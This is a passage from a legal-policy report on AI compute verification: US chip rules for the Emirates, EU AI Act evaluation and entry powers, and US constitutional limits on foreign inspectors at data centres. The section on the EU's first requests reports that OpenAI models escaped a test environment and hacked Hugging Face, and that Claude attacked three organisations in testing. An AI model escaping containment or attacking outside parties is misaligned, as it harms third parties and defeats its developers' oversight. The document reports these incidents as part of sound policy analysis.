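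The United States still controls how the approved companies use their chips. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 chip rule requires a licence for the Emirates unless a transaction involves only preapproved entities. Approval does not override the separate controls on particular uses and users, as the July rule made clear. One of those controls is the new limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so G42 would apparently need a licence to exceed it even though it can buy chips freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company that particular chips carry an unacceptable risk, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

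The April deadline could change who owns the campus. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by then or apply to keep their status, but the rule does not define an American company. Qualifying might require a new headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM (*A chip deadline and a war*, 2026) that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to the status than to restructure for it, but people familiar with the discussions told the Hindustan Times that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. If it does, American authorities could demand records from the parent company in the United States, which would give them much more information than an export officer in the Gulf can collect.

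### What the host gives up and what it keeps

The Saudi terms would depend on agreements that nobody has yet signed, but the other two cases allow a comparison.

| Power or duty | Estonia's premises in Luxembourg | The campus in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Police entry | Only with Estonia's approval, presumed in an emergency | Emirati law applies, unless unpublished terms limit it |
| Court orders | Courts cannot seize the premises, equipment or data | Emirati courts keep their powers, and American courts can order American operators to produce data |
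| Taxation | The agreement has no tax clause, but VAT law can exempt supplies | The host sets the tax rules |
| Power supply | The host must provide premises in full working condition | The host controls the grid |
| Expropriation | The ban on requisition rules it out | Possible, though international law generally requires compensation |
| Protection | The same level as Luxembourg gives itself | A general duty of reasonable care towards foreigners' property |

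Electricity matters far more for AI than for backup databases. A host that promises never to enter a building can still cut off its power from outside. Luxembourg's promise to provide premises in full working condition probably covers power, but no clause deals with power separately. At 5 gigawatts, the Abu Dhabi campus would need about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce, and in a shortage the Emirates would have to choose between the campus and their own cities. An agreement for a site of that size would need rules on who loses power first and how much warning the operator gets.

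Expropriation would be a drastic step, since the United States could cut off replacement chips and technical support, though the seized chips would keep working for years. The Emirates would have little reason to seize chips while they want more of them. A host state that expected to lose its supply anyway might be less deterred.

Luxembourg's duty of protection is unusually definite. Its government told parliament that the building would meet NATO's standards for physical security. Even so, Luxembourg is required only to take appropriate measures, not to guarantee that they will work.

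### The attacks of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that two sites in the Emirates were "directly struck", in Amazon's words, and that a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region. Iran confirmed that it had targeted the company. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

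Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payments were among the services that failed. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its Emirati zones.

Amazon's data centres had no diplomatic immunity, but immunity would not have changed much. An agreement like the one between Estonia and Luxembourg binds only the two states that sign it. It bars Luxembourg's police from entering the building but does not oblige a third country to respect it. A host state can also take its duty to protect a building quite seriously and still fail, as the Emirates did during the war despite intercepting hundreds of missiles.

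The law of armed conflict did apply to Iran, and it protects civilian buildings from deliberate attack. A data centre loses that protection if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A server hall that runs both a bank's payments and an army's intelligence software might lose protection, although the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. The commentary site Defense.info argues that mixing commercial and military work in one facility has become a liability for this reason. A centre that only checked compliance with AI agreements would have a better claim to protection if everyone could see that it did nothing else.

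A data centre's location may protect it better than its legal status. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that adversaries will focus more on data centres as a way to harm their rivals. Estonia guarded against the danger of invasion by keeping a copy of its data far from Russia. A verification centre should likewise keep copies of its records in at least two countries, because a state that had cheated could benefit if a war destroyed the only set.

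### Where a joint verification centre could go

The Estonian agreement would be the best starting text if the United States and China wanted a neutral centre that could test material from each side's training runs and release only the result. It already keeps the host state out, protects the data as archives, provides for binding arbitration and requires two years' notice before it ends. The June 2026 memorandum with Iran provided for neither binding arbitration nor two years' notice.

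But the Estonian agreement was written for one guest state that trusts its host, whereas a joint centre would house the United States and China, which distrust each other. Both would have to approve entry, since otherwise either could let its own people in alone. The emergency clause would have to require American and Chinese staff to accompany firefighters, and perhaps require machines that lock when somebody opens a cabinet. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a smaller version of this problem under the INF Treaty by storing inspection equipment in containers that neither could open without the other present. Staff would also need immunities, which the Estonian agreement does not include.

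The rule for closing the centre would need the most rewriting. Under it, Luxembourg would return everything to Estonia, but a joint centre would hold both sides' secrets and evidence about both sides. Each government would want its own code returned, or destroyed in front of witnesses. They might disagree about the test results, especially if one side was leaving because the results had gone against it.

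An international organisation could hold the lease and the immunities instead of either government. Luxembourg already hosts data centres for such organisations, as its government pointed out when it presented the Estonian agreement. A single agreement between the organisation and its host could cover staff, equipment and tax. The United States and China would still have to make it lawful for their companies to send material there. The November chip rule could also restrict the centre if re-running a Chinese company's work on enough American chips counted as supplying computing power "to or for" that company. The United States would then need to license or exempt the centre.

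A Saudi Private Hub could offer similar protection, and if the law were passed in advance, the parties would not have to wait for a special statute. However, the draft law describes a hub controlled by one guest country, so it is unclear whose law would apply in a hub with two. Neither the United States nor China would want the other's law to apply. An Extended Hub has the same problem, and in a Virtual Hub a Saudi company would run the machines that both sides most needed to trust.

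The Abu Dhabi campus is a poor candidate for neutral ground, even though it will have the chips and the electricity. American companies are to operate much of it, American officials decide who may use its chips, and the UAE fought on the American side in 2026. China would have little reason to send a laboratory's training code there. The campus is more likely to be a site that inspectors need to visit under an AI agreement, and the published American rules leave almost everything about such inspections to Emirati consent.

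## The European Commission's power to examine AI models

The EU's 27 member states have given its executive, the European Commission, standing powers to inspect private companies on their territory. They agreed to this in the EU's treaties and laws, so the Commission does not need a state's permission for each visit. EU regulations also bind companies directly, without a national statute. This avoids the problem in Medellín, where US courts could not enforce an international obligation because Congress had not passed a statute to implement it.

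In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to examine AI models. These powers also cover American and Chinese developers, although neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to them.

### Euratom's right of entry

In 1957 six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, under which the Commission checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its declared use. Article 81 of the founding treaty gives inspectors access at all times to the places and data connected with the material and to the people who work with it. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The state can send escorts, but they may not delay the inspection.

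If an operator refuses entry, the Commission applies for an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. In the United States, officials usually need a judge's warrant if a plant owner refuses entry to the IAEA.

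The Commission can also punish a company by withdrawing its nuclear material or putting it under outside management. In 1990 it placed a German company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months after uranium left its plant for the United States without being recorded.

Even under Euratom, the states kept a national-security exclusion. Its inspectors may not follow material that a state is processing for its armed forces or storing at a military site, so France can make nuclear weapons while all its civilian material stays under inspection. A state can also end Euratom's inspection powers on its territory by leaving. Britain gave notice in March 2017, and the inspectors' powers there ended with the Brexit transition in December 2020. By then Britain had built up its own inspectorate to replace them.

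### Competition inspections and the national judge

Under Regulation 1/2003, Commission officials can arrive unannounced at a company they suspect of fixing prices. They may enter its premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstruction. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal at its Munich offices.

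The Commission has no police, so it needs help from national authorities when a company refuses an inspection. In January 1987 its officials came to the German chemical company Hoechst to look for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst refused to let them search without a court warrant. A Frankfurt court at first declined to issue one because nobody had given it facts to support the suspicion. It issued the warrant at the end of March, and the inspection took place about ten weeks after the first attempt.

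Hoechst challenged the Commission's decisions and lost. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that to enter premises by force, the Commission must go through the national authorities and follow national procedure, including any requirement for a warrant. But the national judge may check only that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive. The EU's own courts decide whether the inspection is necessary.

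In 2002 the Court refined this in a case about Roquette Frères, a French starch company. The Commission must tell the national judge what it suspects, what it is looking for and how it believes the company is involved. The judge can ask for more explanation but cannot demand the evidence in the Commission's file.

An American company has much more protection in a chemical-weapons challenge inspection, where the judge must see the evidence and find probable cause. European companies can accept weaker protection more easily because the EU courts can annul the inspection afterwards and stop the Commission from using what it found. The United States and China have no higher court that both would trust to do this.

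### What the AI Act lets the Commission examine

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must document how they built their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run outright.

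The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing, the Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. It exercises these powers through its AI Office.

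The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Article 91 lets it request the documents a provider has to keep and anything else necessary to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). When it checks these records, the Commission has to rely on what the company wrote.

An evaluation goes further, because officials test the model themselves. *Article 92*, which the European Commission publishes online, lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance. The office may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of member-state representatives, but it does not need their approval or a judge's.

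Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software ordinarily uses to send questions to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, interprets that phrase very broadly. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials interact with it. The Commission can request any access that the provider's own employees have, provided it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

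The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, since a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. But it also removes the company's best record of what the evaluators looked at or copied. Daley's filterability test, under which a host must be able to check what a monitoring channel collected, would be hard to meet with the logs off.

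The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, including members of the 60-person panel described in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must keep business secrets confidential. A provider can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but the Commission decides. By contrast, the INF Treaty let each government reject the other's proposed resident monitors outright.

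The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) had asked for significant changes to an April draft of these rules, including stronger rights of defence and better protection for the security of models. The final text gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It does not require the Commission to examine weights at the provider's own site, the obvious precaution against theft.

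A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act.

### A right to enter offices, added in 2026

In July 2026 the EU added a right to enter buildings, which Article 92 does not give, but only for inspecting AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not the models underneath. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, puts the AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also developed the model, with some exceptions, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing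 AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The new Article 75a closely follows the competition rules. Officials may enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authorities must help the officials, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, the judge applies the Roquette Frères test and may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it submits to the inspection.

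The same amendments postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but left Article 92 unchanged. The Commission can therefore enter premises when it investigates a chatbot, and look inside the model when that is the subject of the investigation. It could probably use both powers against a company like OpenAI, which makes both the chatbot and the model. It would have to keep the legal bases separate, because it might not be able to use information collected under one power for every purpose under the other.

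### The first four months

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

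In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

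Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. More requests for information cannot fully solve that problem, since a company can only hand over what it knows. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from researchers and campaigners who want the EU to independently check providers' claims, such as those about how much computing they use.

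As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine without anyone from the EU testing a model.

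Staffing may be one reason for caution. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised doubt in October about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. If an escaped model had never been on sale in Europe, the companies would have a good argument that the Commission has no power over it. Bloomberg's sources think the Act could still apply, because the escapes might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger if the provider later released the same model in Europe.

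China's rules on generative AI have a similar gap. If an AI agreement allowed inspectors to examine a model only once it was on the market, the examination might come too late.

### When the computers are in America or China

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, gives the exact wording. Such a rule is a fairly ordinary use of the power to prescribe. Accessing a model on a server in Texas is harder, because the Lotus rule bars official acts on foreign soil without permission.

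Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint, in writing, a representative based in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the most advanced class. The representative gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but normally does not hold the model's weights and can only pass on a demand for them.

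Providers comply mainly to keep access to the European market. The Commission can fine a provider or make it withdraw the model, and can collect the fine from the provider's European subsidiaries or from its European customers' payments. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another government's fines, so a company with no assets in the EU could ignore a fine if it was willing to leave the European market. The American threat to delist Chinese companies worked in much the same way.

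A remote evaluation may also need the host state's consent, depending on what the evaluators do. If officials in Brussels query a model through an API, the company's servers in Texas process the queries as they would a customer's. It would be difficult to call that an exercise of EU power in Texas, even though the company gave the officials access under threat of a fine.

An order to hand over source code or weights is easier to challenge. Shurson would allow such orders across borders only in criminal cases, which would rule out orders under the AI Act. EU practice is more permissive. In April 2024, Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, over suspected foreign subsidies, and asked for staff emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that complying could break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court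 refused to suspend the demand, reasoning that the Commission may in principle request information held outside the EU to investigate effects inside it. This was only an interim ruling by one of the EU's own judges, so it is weak evidence of what China or the United States would have to accept.

Even with legal authority, the Commission may not get the data it seeks. In December 2025 its officials spent four days at the Irish premises of the Chinese-owned shopping platform Temu. They have since accused Temu of failing to provide information about its IT systems and certain business records, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026). The accusation is preliminary, but it illustrates how little an inspector can do in a local office if the people who control the data are elsewhere.

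The case for requiring the state's consent is strongest where an EU official in Brussels logs into an American data centre with an employee's privileges, changes the state of the system and has the logs switched off, because this is close to what an inspector would do in the server room. The developer's cooperation might not remove the need for the state's consent, since France's Constitutional Council held in 1999 that a foreign official can infringe sovereignty without compelling anyone. The Commission's evaluation rules do not mention where the servers are. The Commission could avoid most of the problem by asking the provider to run the model on computers in the EU during the test.

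The developer's own government could still forbid this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but a similar rule would leave an American developer unable to obey both the US government and the Commission. Chinese developers would probably need official approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, because the Commission can impose fines and so resembles a law-enforcement body.

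Many Chinese companies, however, publish their models' weights, so the Commission can download such a model and test it in Europe without asking anyone. It would still need the company's help to see the training records.

### American objections

The US government has mostly attacked the EU's digital laws as a whole and has said less about model evaluations. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and complained about foreign governments putting pressure on American technology companies. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890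 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a law other than the AI Act.

The Commission answered in August 2025 that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The AI Act also applies to European developers such as Mistral. American officials can fairly reply that most of the companies facing the strictest duties are American. But the United States uses market access in the same way when it requires European auditors of US-listed companies to accept American inspection, and its November 2026 chip rule regulates whom a Malaysian data centre may serve. American officials would therefore find it awkward to argue that the method itself is unlawful.

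The companies have been more accommodating than their government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they comply with the Act, but Meta did not. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

Trump's threat over chips may matter more than the legal arguments. Europe buys most of its AI chips from American companies, so if the Commission insisted on seeing a developer's weights, the US government could retaliate by restricting chip exports to the data centres where Europe hopes to build its own models.

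## A worked example: foreign inspectors at an American AI data centre

Suppose a cloud company owns a data centre in Texas with 100,000 chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100. It rents 92,000 of them to commercial customers. The other 8,000 sit in a locked hall and process classified material for an American intelligence agency. The United States and China have agreed to limit large training runs. Chinese inspectors may visit the site once a quarter, install permanent logging devices and make one challenge inspection a year. American inspectors have the same rights at a site in China.

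The agreement needs the devices because the site is so fast. In under three hours, its chips working together could perform 10²⁴ operations, the total at which Scher and colleagues' draft bans a training run. Inspectors visiting every three months could count the chips, but would probably miss a banned run that began and ended between visits.

### What the President could do alone

A treaty or a congressional-executive agreement could support all this access, as long as Congress also passed legislation giving the powers to carry it out. A congressional-executive agreement needs only one statute and fewer Senate votes. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If they all voted in favour, a treaty would still need 11 Republican votes, while a statute would normally need four to get past a filibuster,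 plus a House majority and the President's signature.

The President could sign an executive agreement without Congress, but the owner of the data centre could then lawfully turn the inspectors away. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Making a company admit inspectors four times a year is much milder than seizing its factories, but the President would still need legal authority to require this.

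The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to providing that authority. It lets the President demand information and inspect premises when necessary to administer the act, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. But the act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and much of it lapses unless Congress renews it. Bringing Chinese officials into a private building under the act would require a bold reading of it, and the owner would have a good chance of stopping the inspection in court.

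The President has more leverage in practice than these statutes suggest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The Center often criticises Trump, but the events it describes support its argument. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

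An administration could press the owner of a data centre in the same way. However, consent can replace a warrant only if it is voluntary, and an owner who gave in to a threat could later argue that their consent was involuntary.

### What the implementing act must contain

The 1998 chemical weapons act is the obvious starting point, but it would need substantial rewriting. Four visits a year would exceed its annual limit of two routine inspections for most plants. The U.S. Code also requires warrants to have a closing time, which would not suit a permanent logging device.

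An act for this agreement would need at least:

- A duty to register chips, and a licence to operate more than a set number of them, with inspection as one of its conditions.
- A warrant procedure for visits that an owner refuses, and a separate one for challenge inspections.
- Authority for the logging devices, with rules on who owns them, what they may record and who repairs them.
- Limits on access to customers' code and data.
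- Immunity for the Chinese inspectors, and American officials in charge of any compelled search, which would also weaken an objection under the Appointments Clause.
- Compensation for owners, and exemptions from the export, privacy and state trespass laws that would otherwise apply.
- Penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The main AI bill before Congress would allow penalties of $1 million per violation per day, 40 times the maximum in the nuclear act of 2006.

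The 1998 act also requires the President to send Congress an annual report that names every company that reported data and gives the number of inspections. An AI act should probably include the same requirement, so that Congress can see whether inspections are taking place.

### Is AI computing closely regulated?

Congress could let inspectors in without a warrant if AI computing were a closely regulated industry, but at present it almost certainly isn't. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were making their own rules because there was no comprehensive federal law.

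The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would come closest to changing this. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the invented site could perform in about 12 days. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

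The bill applies to companies that train models. It would not cover a company that only rents out chips, even if every frontier model in the country were trained in its data centres. The bill is also not close to passing in its present form. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several rival bills, including one to pause advanced AI development until Congress has created a safety agency, and calls the outcome uncertain because of divided government. The White House may also resist, because its March 2026 legislative framework opposed any new federal body to make AI rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*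 (2026).

Even if the bill passed, the Supreme Court's decision in Patel, which counted only four closely regulated industries, would be a serious obstacle. The government's best reply is Donovan v. Dewey, the mining case, where the Court reasoned that an industry can count as closely regulated without a long history of regulation, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A licensing law with regular inspections of large data centres might persuade a court that AI computing qualifies too. A law that only made developers publish safety plans and hire auditors probably would not.

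The answer makes little practical difference for the quarterly visits. The agreement fixes which sites inspectors visit and how often, so a judge could easily find neutral criteria and issue an administrative warrant. The challenge inspection is harder. The 2006 act's administrative warrant for suspected false reports fits a licensed data centre better than the criminal warrant that the 1998 act requires, but officials would still need evidence to show a judge.

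### Customers' data

The owner can consent to a search of its own halls and records, but most of the computing belongs to its customers. In Chapman v. United States (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented out. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in a Harvard law journal, Lu (2025) works out how far similar protection might extend to cloud customers.

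Lu's answer depends on the kind of data. Under the third-party doctrine, courts have long held that people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu expects courts to treat a cloud company's usage records the same way, including how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Code, training data and model weights have a stronger claim to protection, especially if the customer has encrypted them. The large cloud companies also sell confidential computing, which prevents even their own staff from seeing the data, and a customer who pays for it has plainly tried to keep the data private.

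Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption creates no right to privacy because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given much more weight to how people use technology, and the Court's latest decision supports Lu.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that were within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery, and Google gave them about two hours of data on Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The majority rejected both arguments. It compared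 the data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

That comparison was not necessary to the decision, as Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) points out, so lower courts need not follow it. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that customers give up all protection for training code by uploading it to a rented server. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) goes further by finding serious doubt about whether the third-party doctrine still works for digital information. Inspectors can probably still safely read usage records. The Court distinguished phone location from bank records and dialled numbers because location reveals so much about a person's life, and a company's chip-hours reveal far less.

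A power meter or a chip counter therefore raises few problems. A device that searches every customer's traffic for a banned run raises many, because it would start with a pattern and work back to a customer, much like the warrant in Chatrie. The Court left open whether such a warrant can be valid. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that one such warrant was a forbidden general warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In a separate opinion that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that police had obtained more sensitive data at each stage without going back to a judge.

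An AI agreement could meet that objection by allowing inspection in stages. The device would report only the total amount of computing, and inspectors would compare it with the jobs the owner had declared. If the figures did not match, they could ask for records of the unexplained job with the customer's name removed. They would need a judge's warrant before anyone opened the code.

The government might also argue that using a narrow enough device is not a search. In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff at a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs. A program that read everything inside a chip but reported only whether the run was banned would be similar, provided it made almost no mistakes. However, the Court has found a search where police physically attached a tracker to a car, and somebody would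 have to attach this device to the owner's or customer's equipment.

Congress could instead make the cloud company do the monitoring, but this would not avoid the Fourth Amendment. Lu explains that courts generally treat a company as private when it searches for its own reasons and reports what it finds, but may treat it as the government's agent when a law makes it search. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software might violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. That claim is more speculative, since courts have not settled how far code counts as speech. Lu accepts that the government can probably require companies to report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run, but doubts that it can as easily make them judge whether a customer's model is dangerous.

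The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what cloud companies may disclose. Its ban on volunteering customers' usage records applies only to disclosures to American federal, state and local authorities. The owner could therefore give a usage log to a Chinese inspector, but might break the law by giving it to the inspector's American escort without a subpoena or other legal process. The Act bars companies from volunteering the contents of customers' files to anyone, with exceptions such as the customer's consent.

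The simplest solution is to get that consent in advance. Courts disagree about whether people waive their privacy by accepting a company's terms of service, but Lu describes a New York case in which the judge was willing to treat sufficiently clear terms as consent. The implementing act could require every large cloud contract to state plainly that foreign inspectors may examine specified records. A business that negotiates a contract for 5,000 chips would find it harder than a phone user to claim that it did not know the terms. Some customers would leave, perhaps for smaller data centres that the agreement did not cover.

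### Devices, visits and trade secrets as takings

Installing the logging devices would probably count as a taking of property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay. In Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV (1982), a Manhattan landlord challenged a New York law that made her let a cable-television company keep a cable and two boxes on her roof. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however little space it uses and however good the reason for it. A Chinese device bolted into the owner's racks would fit that description closely.

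The compensation owed might be small. New York had set the usual payment to landlords at $1, and the owner of the data centre could claim a fair rent for the space. The owner would lose much more if customers left because of the device, but courts generally do not award compensation for such losses.

Congress might avoid paying even the rent by making the company buy and own the devices. The Court distinguished Loretto's case from rules that require landlords to provide mailboxes or smoke detectors. But China would not readily trust a device owned by the company being monitored. Both governments would at least need to test the device before installation and seal it afterwards.

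It is less clear whether the quarterly visits would be a taking. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. It ruled six to three that this right of entry was a taking, even though the organisers were there only part of the time. On that reasoning, a right for Chinese inspectors to enter four times a year could also be a taking.

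The majority made exceptions that would probably cover the visits. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property right, so the government should owe no compensation for entering under a valid warrant. The government may also make access a condition of a benefit such as a permit, if the access is suitably related to the benefit and proportionate to the risk. The Court gave health and safety inspections as an example.

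The owner would answer that running computers is an ordinary business and that permission to do so is not a government benefit. It could cite Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege for which the government could demand part of the crop. The government would compare large AI clusters to pesticides, whose sale the Court has treated as a benefit to which the government can attach conditions. That comparison is more convincing for a site that can perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days than for a university with 24 chips.

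Trade secrets could be by far the most expensive item. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which planned to use some of it to assess competitors' products and to disclose some to the public. The Court held that trade secrets are property. It could be a taking if the agency used or disclosed data submitted between 1972 and 1978 in breach of the confidentiality that the law then promised. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms when it applied to sell its products.

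An AI company would therefore have a stronger claim over models it had trained before Congress passed the implementing act than over later ones. Congress could reduce the cost by announcing the inspection terms well in advance and by keeping inspectors away from existing weights, which they would rarely need to measure computing. If the act promised confidentiality and an inspector then leaked a training method, the company would have a good argument for payment. The loss could run to billions of dollars, because the method would no longer be secret once competitors knew it.

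The government might reply that the leak was China's act. The 1998 act addresses this problem by letting owners of chemical plants sue the United States over takings and other wrongs committed by the international inspectors. An AI act should copy that provision, because the Chinese inspectors would have immunity and few American companies would expect to recover anything in a Chinese court. American taxpayers would then have to pay for any misconduct by the inspectors, which could make the bill harder to pass.

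None of these claims would normally stop an inspection. The Court held in Monsanto that a company cannot block a lawful taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards, usually in the Court of Federal Claims.

### When showing is exporting

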